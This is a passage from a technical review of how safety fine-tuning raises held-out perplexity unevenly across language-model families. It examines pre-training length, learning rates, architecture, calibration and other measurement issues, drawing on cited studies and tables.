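| 3B | 26.1 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| 7B | 45.7 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 1.1 |

For every 10 points of safety gained with supervised fine-tuning, the models lost 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 points on IFEval, in order of size. With DPO, they lost 1.8, 1.3 and 0.6. Whether smaller models lost more depended on the training method, even within one family.

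How much safety training a model needs may depend less on its size than on its family. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), a model's response to DPO depended mostly on whether it was a Llama 3.1 or a Qwen 2.5. After 1,000 training examples, the 8B Llama chat model was safer than the 72B Qwen one.

A fair test of size would involve training each model at several strengths and plotting held-out perplexity against safety, so that readers could compare models at the same level of safety. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) plots perplexity on Wikipedia sentences against toxicity for steering methods in Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B and 7B. Researchers could do the same for refusal training, tuning the learning rate separately for each size.

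## Which training and architectural differences could explain uneven damage?

On current evidence, differences in training explain uneven damage better than differences in architecture. The best-tested cause is the length of pre-training. The longer a small model has been pre-trained, the more its perplexity rises after the same change to its weights. Learning rates in pre-training and fine-tuning also matter. Architecture may also contribute, but none of the studies below trained two architectures identically and then applied safety fine-tuning to both.

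The table ranks the candidate causes by how well researchers have tested them. In a controlled test, only that cause changes. Very few of these tests used safety data.

| Candidate cause | Controlled test? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training length | Yes, up to 150M parameters | Loss on pre-training text |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | Yes, up to about 1B | Loss and benchmark scores |
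| Pre-training learning rate | Yes, at 60M | Loss on pre-training text |
| Adapters or full fine-tuning | Partly | Loss on older kinds of text |
| Overlap between training and test text | Partly | Loss on older kinds of text |
| Earlier instruction tuning | Partly | Perplexity |
| Vocabulary and output embeddings | Within models only | Loss on older kinds of text |
| Very large activations | Only by deleting them | Perplexity |
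| Placement of normalisation | No | Size of internal values |
| Gated feed-forward layers | No | Size of internal values |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | No | Nothing relevant |

### Pre-training length

The main experiment comes from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on six amounts of C4 web text, from 4 to 128 billion tokens. Models of the same size shared an architecture and a peak learning rate, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run.

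They then changed the finished models in two ways. First, they added random noise to the weights, scaled to the size of each layer's weights before pre-training so that it was equally strong however long a model had trained. Second, they fine-tuned the models on ten datasets, including mathematics problems, Python code and film reviews. At a given learning rate, fine-tuning moved the weights about the same distance regardless of the length of pre-training, so this also came close to comparing equal changes.

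In both tests, the rise in C4 perplexity grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens, a pattern Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer-trained models started with lower perplexity, but when the change was large enough, their greater sensitivity eventually left them with higher perplexity than models trained on less text. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It began at fewer tokens when the noise was stronger or the learning rate was higher.

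The paper reports differences in perplexity rather than ratios. This doesn't weaken the result, because the difference grew while the starting perplexity fell, so the ratio grew even faster. An appendix mentions a cut-off of 6 for C4 perplexity, which is implausibly low for models this small. Some of the plotted values may therefore be log-losses, but the ratio would still have grown.

On four of the six datasets in the main results, C4 perplexity after fine-tuning eventually rose with longer pre-training, even with the best learning rate for each model.

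Springer and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$-th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

The $-\sigma_n^2$ term is the benefit of learning the feature. The $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ term is extra damage, because the weights that encode the feature also amplify the noise. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 2, learning a feature of strength 3 can lower the noisy loss by up to 3, whereas learning one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Longer training adds progressively weaker features, so it eventually raises the noisy loss.

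#### Larger models

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B (versions saved during pre-training) on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

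The results are benchmark scores, not perplexities, and the dataset mixes helpfulness with safety. The checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had been trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate.

The effect did not appear in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had seen far less text for its size. OLMo-1B began to show the effect at roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, and the 7B model had about 430. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,900 and Llama-2-7B has 286, so pre-training length could help explain why Llama 3.1's perplexity rose so much more than Llama 2's after DPO. Model size might also matter in its own right, and the threshold in tokens per parameter may vary with size.

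*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also finds that longer pre-training can make fine-tuning less stable in OLMo and in some versions of the older language model BERT, although it made small image models more stable.

### Curvature

A second-order expansion of the loss shows why equal changes can do unequal damage. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the pre-training loss. Then

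$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

After long pre-training the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is small, so the last term accounts for most of the rise:

$$L(\theta + \Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

The rise in log-loss depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and on $\kappa$, the loss's curvature in that direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another. Moving the first by 0.1 raises log-loss by 0.5 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 1.65. Moving the second by the same amount raises log-loss by only 0.005 nats.

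*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this curvature in 60-million-parameter models that were pre-trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning increased with the number of pre-training tokens, as the explanation requires.

The quadratic approximation is much less reliable for large changes. Springer and colleagues found the actual loss then rose well above the estimate, whereas Watts and colleagues found the estimate was usually too high. The two teams used different models, fine-tuning data and ranges of training. Curvature could therefore plausibly explain a difference between two models, but it can't be used to predict how much a method that doubles perplexity in one family will raise it in a new one.

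Curvature is also hard to compare between architectures. Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, can make a model's output independent of the overall size of some weights. Doubling those weights then leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the curvature along them by four. The same change to the weights would therefore do less damage in the rescaled model than in the original, even though both started with identical predictions.

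### Learning rate in pre-training

The number of tokens may matter partly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. This lets the model settle into more sharply curved regions of the loss.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, two models whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end. They estimated curvature by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. The estimate stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

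Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they note that their evidence is correlational. Their conclusion is consistent with the experiment by Springer and colleagues. Every run in that experiment ended at a learning rate of zero, but the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, so training length and decay increased together.

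Watts and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning-rate schedule by holding pre-training at 192 billion tokens. Among models that had learned code equally well, those pre-trained with a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final decay had lost less of their ability to predict web text. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of training, gave the best trade-off between learning code and retaining that ability, although a 20% decay gave the best base model. An optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss landscape reduced the rise in loss from about 0.5 to 0.1.

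Two base models with the same architecture, the same number of training tokens and almost the same perplexity can respond very differently to fine-tuning, so token counts alone are a poor predictor of which model family is more easily damaged.

### Learning rate in fine-tuning

A higher learning rate in fine-tuning usually does more damage, even when the model reaches the same training loss. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates scored lower on six general tests, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's.

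Their explanation is that the distance a step moves the representations grows in proportion to the step's size, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size $a$ lowers the training loss by $a - a^2/2$. A step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.18, and a step of 0.8 lowers it by 0.48. Reaching the same total reduction with the larger steps therefore takes 50% more movement.

Han, Song and Park (2026) show in *A Deafening Silence* how easily an effect of learning rate could be mistaken for a difference between model families. They trained several models on Korean text and measured the rise in log-loss on English and code. The table combines separate sets of runs, which all used 40 million tokens except for OLMo 2 at the lower learning rate, which used 60 million.

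| Model | Learning rate 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.14 | 0.63 | |
| Pythia-410M | | 0.66 | |
| Pythia-1.4B | | 0.47 | |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | | 0.36 | |
| OLMo-2-1B | | 0.40 | 1.14 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the most and least affected models differ by less than a factor of two. Roughly tripling the rate multiplied the rise in perplexity by 4.6 in Qwen and 2.8 in OLMo 2. OLMo 2 and TinyLlama are about equally fragile at the same rate, but OLMo 2 looks three times as fragile when each model is judged at the rate at which it learned Korean best.

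Learning rate alone could account for the difference between the DPO results for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Llama 2 trained at a tenth of the rate listed for Llama 3.1, and Springer and colleagues found that the distance the weights move is roughly proportional to the learning rate. In the quadratic approximation, moving ten times as far makes the rise in loss a hundred times as large. The rise in Llama 3.1 was only about nine times the rise in Llama 2.

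The transition between training stages can also matter. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining harmed OLMo-1B less when researchers switched gradually from the pre-training loss to instruction tuning instead of all at once.

### Adapters and the starting model

In the detoxification study by Wang and colleagues, adapters greatly reduced the damage to the 530B model. But adapters differ from full fine-tuning in several ways, so the benefit may not come from training fewer weights.

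LoRA normally leaves the output layer fixed. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Full fine-tuning on Korean raised log-loss on the older text by 0.137 nats, and LoRA raised it by 0.121 while learning 27% less Korean. When they trained the output layer alongside the adapter, log-loss rose by 2.82 nats, because LoRA's learning rate, ten times that of full fine-tuning, was too high for the output layer.

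LoRA also gave some protection. Training all of TinyLlama's weights except the output layer at LoRA's high learning rate raised log-loss by 5.13 nats, while LoRA at the same rate raised it by only 0.062. A safety study that uses LoRA for large models and full fine-tuning for small ones therefore changes at least three things besides size: the number of trainable weights, the learning rate and the treatment of the output layer.

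Earlier instruction tuning can even change whether further fine-tuning raises or lowers perplexity. For example, training on multiple-choice questions slightly raised held-out perplexity in Llama-2-7B but lowered it in the chat version. The same safety data could therefore raise perplexity in one family's base model and lower it in another family's chat model, even if the two families were equally robust.

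### Overlap between the training and test text

Fine-tuning should do less damage to a model's performance on text that resembles the new training data. Han and colleagues measure one kind of overlap by calculating how much of the test text consists of under-exposed tokens, which they define as tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new training data.

| New training data | Pythia-410M: under-exposed | Rise (nats) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: under-exposed | Rise (nats) |
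|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 52.5% | 0.181 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 61.3% | 0.626 |

The ranking is the same in both models, but the share of under-exposed tokens doesn't predict how much the loss rises. In Qwen, mathematics and code left almost the same share of tokens under-exposed, yet code raised the loss seven times as much. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the learning rates differed between datasets and each test set left out the kind of text used for training.

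When teams test model families on different text, overlap between the training and test text can make one family look better than another. For example, the unlearning method RMU usually uses WikiText as its retain set, so after RMU, a family tested on WikiText will seem more robust than one tested on fiction.

### A control without safety data

One experiment shows that model families can respond differently to fine-tuning even when the training data has nothing to do with safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers in English, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six instruction-tuned models, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, on one language at a time.

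Perplexity on English WikiText-2 fell after one pass through the data, which fits the idea that further training can undo part of the rise from instruction tuning. Perplexity in the training language mostly stayed close to its starting value. The exception was Irish, where training lowered perplexity in Gemma and Qwen but raised it in Llama.

If the training data had been about refusing dangerous requests, someone might have concluded that safety training harms Llama but helps Gemma and Qwen. A study of several families therefore needs control models trained on the same amount of harmless text.

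The Irish result, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as a difference between architectures, doesn't show that architecture is responsible, because the three families also differ in their pre-training data. Their developers don't publish how much of that data is Irish. Native speakers also judged 17% of a sample of the Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Training on flawed Irish might still help a model that is weak in the language and harm one that is stronger. Comparing the models' Irish perplexities before fine-tuning would be a first check on this explanation.

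Perplexity can be a misleading sign of safety. In the same study, English fine-tuning improved the smallest Gemma model's English perplexity but raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 30.2% to 65.5%.

### Normalisation

Most comparisons of architecture have the same weakness as the Irish result. For example, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) compares a translation model with a separate encoder to a Qwen model without one. Both forgot languages during fine-tuning, but their pre-training data differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

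Normalisation is a reasonable place to look for an architectural effect. A language model passes a vector, the hidden state, through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to it. In the common pre-norm design, the block normalises its input only:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$$

Some newer models also normalise what the block adds:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \text{Norm}\big(F(\text{Norm}(h))\big)$$

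*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls the second design Peri-LN and lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use it.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each block in a pre-norm model responds mainly to the direction of the hidden state it receives. If an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 1, a hidden state of length 10 turns by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 100 turns by only 0.6 degrees. Hidden states in these models can grow rapidly with depth, so edits to their later layers might do less harm.

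Peri-LN limits the growth of hidden states, according to *Peri-LN* (2025), so the same added vector could have a larger effect. But its second normalisation cancels any edit that only changes the size of a block's output. These two effects work in opposite directions. The studies measured training stability and the size of hidden states, not perplexity after fine-tuning, so the idea that normalisation makes some families more robust to safety training is still a hypothesis.

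### Very large activations

Some models contain a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token or at punctuation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that they work as constants. Setting them to zero raises perplexity drastically, but replacing them with their average values has almost no effect.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, with the beginning-of-sequence token included. The last two columns show each model's block design.

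| Model | Original | Large activations set to zero | Normalises | Gated layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | Input | No |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | Input | No |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | Input | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | Input | Yes |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | Input | Yes |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | Input | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | Input and output | Yes |
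| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | Input and output | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | Input and output | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | Input and output | Yes |

The models that also normalise their blocks' outputs depended less on these activations than Llama 2, Mistral and the first OLMo did. OLMo-2-7B, which is in the first group, had none. But Phi-4 is an exception, and the results vary greatly within Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Owen and colleagues found no clear feature that distinguished the models that need these activations from those that don't.

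A safety edit that shifted such a constant could damage every prediction that relies on it, as may have happened when ProFS removed GPT-2's mean direction. But deleting an activation is far more drastic than ordinary fine-tuning, and the test doesn't show whether safety training changes these values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* attributes their growth to weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, so their size doesn't depend on architecture alone.

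The table may also help explain the suspicious Gemma result in the DPO experiment. Gemma-2-2B's starting perplexity in that experiment was about 100, whereas Owen and colleagues measured 8.05. When they deleted the model's large activations, its perplexity rose to 101.73. They also found that these activations disappear from Gemma 2 if the beginning-of-sequence token is missing. The closeness of 101.73 to 100 could be a coincidence, but it strengthens the case that Yang and colleagues left the token out.

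### Gated feed-forward layers

Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of values together:

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_3\big(g(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x\big)$$

Here $g$ is a simple non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. GPT-2, OPT and Falcon have only one set. Multiplication could amplify an edit, since if training raises both factors by 10%, their product rises by 21%. It could also dampen an edit, because a gate close to zero suppresses the effect of any change in the other factor.

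Gating might also matter by producing very large activations, though *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that these can occur without gating. They appeared in models with gated feed-forward layers, ordinary ones, a single linear layer, or no feed-forward layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that without the feed-forward layer, the activations still appear but fade in later layers. So feed-forward layers, gated or not, seem to help sustain them.

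The safety results give little support to gating as the main cause. Llama 3.1 and Mistral have the same kind of gated layer, with the same dimensions, but their perplexity rose by very different amounts after DPO. Falcon has no gates, yet task arithmetic damaged it more than the other families, and the ranking of families by damage changed with other methods.

### Vocabulary and shared embeddings

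A large vocabulary could make a model more fragile through its output layer, which stores a vector called an output embedding for every token. Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting in their Korean experiments to tokens that rarely or never appear in the new data. If $h$ is the final hidden state, $y$ the correct next token and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$, the gradient on that token's output embedding $w_t$ is

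$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y]\big)\,h$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[t = y]$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. A token that never appears in training is never correct, so every training position pushes its score down. Each gradient is tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, divides it by a running estimate of its size, so a gradient of 0.000001 that always points the same way moves a weight about as far as a steady gradient of 0.01.

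Han and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the model during training. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the rise in log-loss in five models, without reducing what they learned. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings, which represent the model's input tokens, had almost no effect in the four models that store these separately from the output weights.

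With a larger vocabulary, more tokens are missing from a small safety dataset, so this mechanism could do more damage in Llama 3.1 (about 128,000 tokens) than in Llama 2 or Mistral 7B (about 32,000 each). That fits the order of the DPO results. But Llama 3.1 also had much longer pre-training than Llama 2, and Han and colleagues did not compare models that differ only in vocabulary size.

English safety data may not trigger the mechanism strongly. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on Alpaca, an English instruction dataset, freezing the whole output layer removed less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%. DPO should weaken the mechanism further, because the preferred and rejected answers push absent tokens in opposite directions and partly cancel out. This prediction follows from the formula but is untested.

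Some models use a single table for input and output embeddings. In these models, drift in a rare token's vector affects both how the model predicts the token and how it processes the token as input, which could amplify the damage. Training the output layer alongside LoRA multiplied forgetting by 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which shares its embeddings, and by 16 in TinyLlama, which doesn't. The two models differ in many other ways, so this gap is only weak evidence about the effect of sharing.

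### Mixture-of-experts routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many feed-forward blocks, which are called experts. Routing could limit how much safety training worsens the model's predictions on ordinary text. If harmful requests mostly activate certain experts, the others receive little or no gradient and change very little.

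Mixture-of-experts routing could also amplify a small edit. Suppose the router picks the expert with the highest score, and two experts score 2.00 and 1.99. Raising the second score by 0.02 sends the token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different. If this happened at many positions in an article, a tiny change to the weights could raise perplexity noticeably.

Both effects are hypotheses. Testing them would require counting how often safety training changes the choice of expert on ordinary text, and checking whether the loss rises mainly at the positions where the choice changes.

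### Separating architecture from training

An experiment to separate the effects of training and architecture would have to begin before pre-training. Researchers could train small models in every combination of two normalisation designs, gated or ordinary feed-forward layers, and short or long pre-training. Using three random seeds for each combination would require 24 runs. Model size, tokeniser, data order and learning-rate schedule would stay the same, and only the longer runs would see the extra text.

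Each finished model would then go through the same detoxification training at several learning rates. Detoxification is a better choice than refusal training here because very small models don't follow requests well. One control group would receive the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, and another would have random noise added to its weights, scaled to their size. The researchers would compare the rise in held-out log-loss between models that had become equally non-toxic.

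If architecture matters, fine-tuning should raise perplexity by different amounts in different designs at both lengths of pre-training. If length matters, perplexity should rise more in the longer-trained models of every design. This experiment could also detect a design that is fragile only after long pre-training, which a comparison of released families could not. Vocabulary size would need separate runs scored in bits per byte, because changing it changes the tokeniser.

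Experiments at this scale are feasible, since Watts and colleagues carried out more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs for their study. Starting with existing models would take less compute. Owen and colleagues, for example, trained six variants of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 billion tokens, and the largest activation ranged from 45 to 1,512 across the six. Giving them all the same safety training would show whether large activations make a model more fragile.

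## Does higher perplexity mean the model has lost ability?

A rise in held-out perplexity doesn't by itself show that a model has lost ability. The model may have lost knowledge, but perplexity can also rise because its probabilities have become too extreme or have shifted toward a different kind of text. There is some evidence that each of these happens after post-training, though little of it isolates the effect of safety training.

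### Three kinds of rise

Suppose an article says the capital of Australia is Canberra. A model that has lost knowledge might now assign "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", and it would probably also get a quiz question about Australia's capital wrong.

An overconfident model still ranks the words correctly but gives the most likely ones too much probability. Suppose that in some context one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. If training moves these to 0.95 and 0.05, the loss rises to 0.93 nats and perplexity increases by 38%, but the model still ranks the same word first.

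A model may have higher perplexity on encyclopaedia articles without having lost the ability to predict how they continue. If it processes an article as part of a conversation, it will assign some probability to a reply or a warning, which leaves less for the article's actual next words.

| Cause of the rise | Benchmark scores | Loss after fitting a temperature | Loss inside a suitable chat prompt |
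|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Fall | Still higher | Still higher |
| Overconfidence | Stay the same | Returns to normal | Still higher |
| Different expectations | Stay the same in the usual format | Mostly still higher | Falls towards normal |

Fitting a temperature means dividing all the model's raw scores $z_i$ by one number, $\tau$, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

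A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly without changing the order of the words. In the example, a temperature of about 3.5 turns 0.95 and 0.05 back into 0.7 and 0.3. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) shows that the best temperature for an existing text is the one at which the raw scores of the actual tokens add up to their expected total under the model's probabilities. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the best temperature averaged 1.06 on WikiText and 0.92 on Python code, so the model's confidence was already about right. If the best temperature for a chat model were much higher on the same articles, and using it lowered the loss to the base model's level, overconfidence would explain the rise in perplexity.

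None of these tests is conclusive alone. Benchmarks cover only a small part of a model's knowledge, so the stable scores after ProFS don't prove that the edit removed nothing. Scores have also fallen on some tests after RLHF. In the Shannon game, Llama 2's chat models ranked the right word lower, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. But a word's rank could fall either because the model lost knowledge or because it now predicts a different kind of text.

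### Grammar in Urdu

*UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical Urdu. It contains 5,696 pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. Native speakers chose the sentence intended to be grammatical 96% of the time.

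| Gemma 3 size | Base | Instruction-tuned | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| 4B | 88.1% | 78.9% | 9.2 |
| 12B | 92.7% | 85.9% | 6.8 |
| 27B | 92.4% | 86.8% | 5.6 |

Adeeba and colleagues report that the base models were significantly better at 1B, 4B and 12B, but not at 27B. However, the gap at 27B is almost as large as at 12B. Applying the same statistical test (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) to the published scores for the ten types of grammar gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the 27B gap is probably real too. Half of it comes from one type, sentences such as "I liked this blog post", in which Urdu puts "I" in a special case. Accuracy on these fell from 84% to 56%, close to guessing.

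Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation for these gaps because it would affect both sentences in a pair. The tuned models may have forgotten some Urdu, or they may have done worse because the sentences were isolated, with no request attached. Testing the models inside the chat format would help distinguish between these explanations.

This loss doesn't always happen. Alif, an instruction-tuned model based on Llama 3.1 8B with extra pre-training on Urdu, scored 93.3%, compared with 90.7% for the base version of Llama 3 8B.

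### Calibration after preference training

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, its error is 20 percentage points.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) report in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that OpenAI first noticed that RLHF had made GPT-4's calibration worse. They measured calibration on multiple-choice questions in four models trained with RLHF or DPO, including versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral. The calibration errors ranged from 14 to 20 points. Fitting a temperature reduced them to 6–11 points without changing any answers, so about half of the error was simple overconfidence.

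Xiao and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches a model to favour the preferred answer more strongly than people do, and that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions. But they deliberately picked poorly calibrated models. Because Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, they used a version with different post-training.

A temperature that works on one kind of text can fail on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of Llama 3.1. A temperature fitted on similar multiple-choice questions left an error of 2.2 points, but one fitted on general instructions raised it from 17.8 to 25.1 points. Anyone using a temperature to explain a rise in perplexity on Wikipedia should therefore fit it on other Wikipedia articles.

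Both studies make it likely that overconfidence contributes to the rise in perplexity, but they can't show how much, because they measured confidence in answer letters, not in the words of an article.

### Human reading times

People take longer to read words they don't expect. Psycholinguists therefore use a language model's surprisal, the negative log-probability of each word, to predict reading times. If instruction tuning made a model's word probabilities less like human expectations, these predictions should get worse.

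Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested this on reading data from Dundee, which used eye tracking, and Natural Stories, in which readers pressed a key to reveal each word. They predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the fit. In the table, a higher fit is better, and perplexity is calculated per unit of the reading data, so differences between tokenisers don't distort it.

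| Model | Dundee: perplexity ratio | Dundee: fit, base → tuned | Natural Stories: perplexity ratio | Natural Stories: fit, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.01 | 10.33 → 8.97 | 1.41 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.64 | 9.44 → 9.13 | 1.35 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.43 | 8.21 → 8.67 | 1.38 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 1.34 | 9.08 → 11.18 | 1.27 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 1.19 | 8.53 → 9.06 | 1.14 | 5.35 → 5.49 |

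Perplexity rose in all ten cases, but the fit between surprisal and reading times improved in eight. These results don't support a simple claim that tuned models predict reading times worse, although the fit worsened for GPT-3.5. It also worsened in all six Llama 2 comparisons when Kuribayashi and colleagues replaced surprisal with entropy, the model's uncertainty before it sees the word.

Among base models, those with higher perplexity tend to fit human reading times better. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that the fit usually peaks after about two billion training tokens, and that more training makes a model's expectations less like a reader's. Given their higher perplexity, the tuned models should therefore have fit better than they did. In 32 of 34 comparisons, which include the entropy measures, they fell below the trend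 for base models of similar perplexity. So instruction tuning doesn't simply turn a strong predictor into a weaker, more human-like one.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also checked whether the tuned models' results arose only because the prompts were bare sentence fragments. Explicitly instructing the models to predict the next word gave consistent results, which counts against that explanation here.

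Other studies also report mixed results. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found that instruction tuning left the fit to reading times unchanged or made it worse in half of its models. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) shows that a temperature above 1 can improve the fit without changing the ranking of words. The fit therefore depends on a model's confidence as well as its knowledge.

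*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model whose perplexity rose without a loss of ability. Garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", mislead readers and slow them down. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on such sentences raised its perplexity on the Natural Stories corpus from 53 to 80. But the fine-tuned model accounted for 73–83% of the extra reading time on new garden-path sentences, compared with 7–19% before fine-tuning, and it also predicted reading times on ordinary text better.

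### When incoherent answers look unsafe

A model can get better at one task while becoming useless at others. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* fine-tuned Llama and Qwen chat models on narrow tasks, including science questions answered with a single letter. It then gave them 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

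After the science training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 86% to 91%, but Llama Guard marked 36% of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe, up from 7%. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 27% to 49%. Many of these answers were single letters, which are harmless. The training had taught the models to treat every prompt as a multiple-choice question, and Llama Guard misclassified the resulting meaningless answers as unsafe.

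The study used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of model outputs, and higher perplexity went with more answers marked as unsafe. It recommends always reporting output perplexity alongside safety scores. This is sensible, but a measure of repetition is also needed, because a model that repeats itself can have very low output perplexity.

### What an assistant needs

Users want a deployed assistant to give correct and coherent answers, not to predict arbitrary web text, which is often neither. An assistant that assigned a common misconception a probability matching its frequency on the web would have lower perplexity on web text but be less useful.

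Some of the rise may even come from making the model's output more coherent. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared models' entropy on their own writing with their log-loss on human text. Ideally the two would be equal. On Wikipedia articles, stories and code, base models' entropy was too high, and it grew as they generated more text and errors built up. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log-loss, as did sampling at a temperature below 1. In the largest models, instruction tuning made entropy too low.

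Cao and colleagues also prove that, in principle, a model can become coherent without any rise in log-loss. Their method adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose that token. The method depends on predicting this uncertainty accurately and is far too slow to use.

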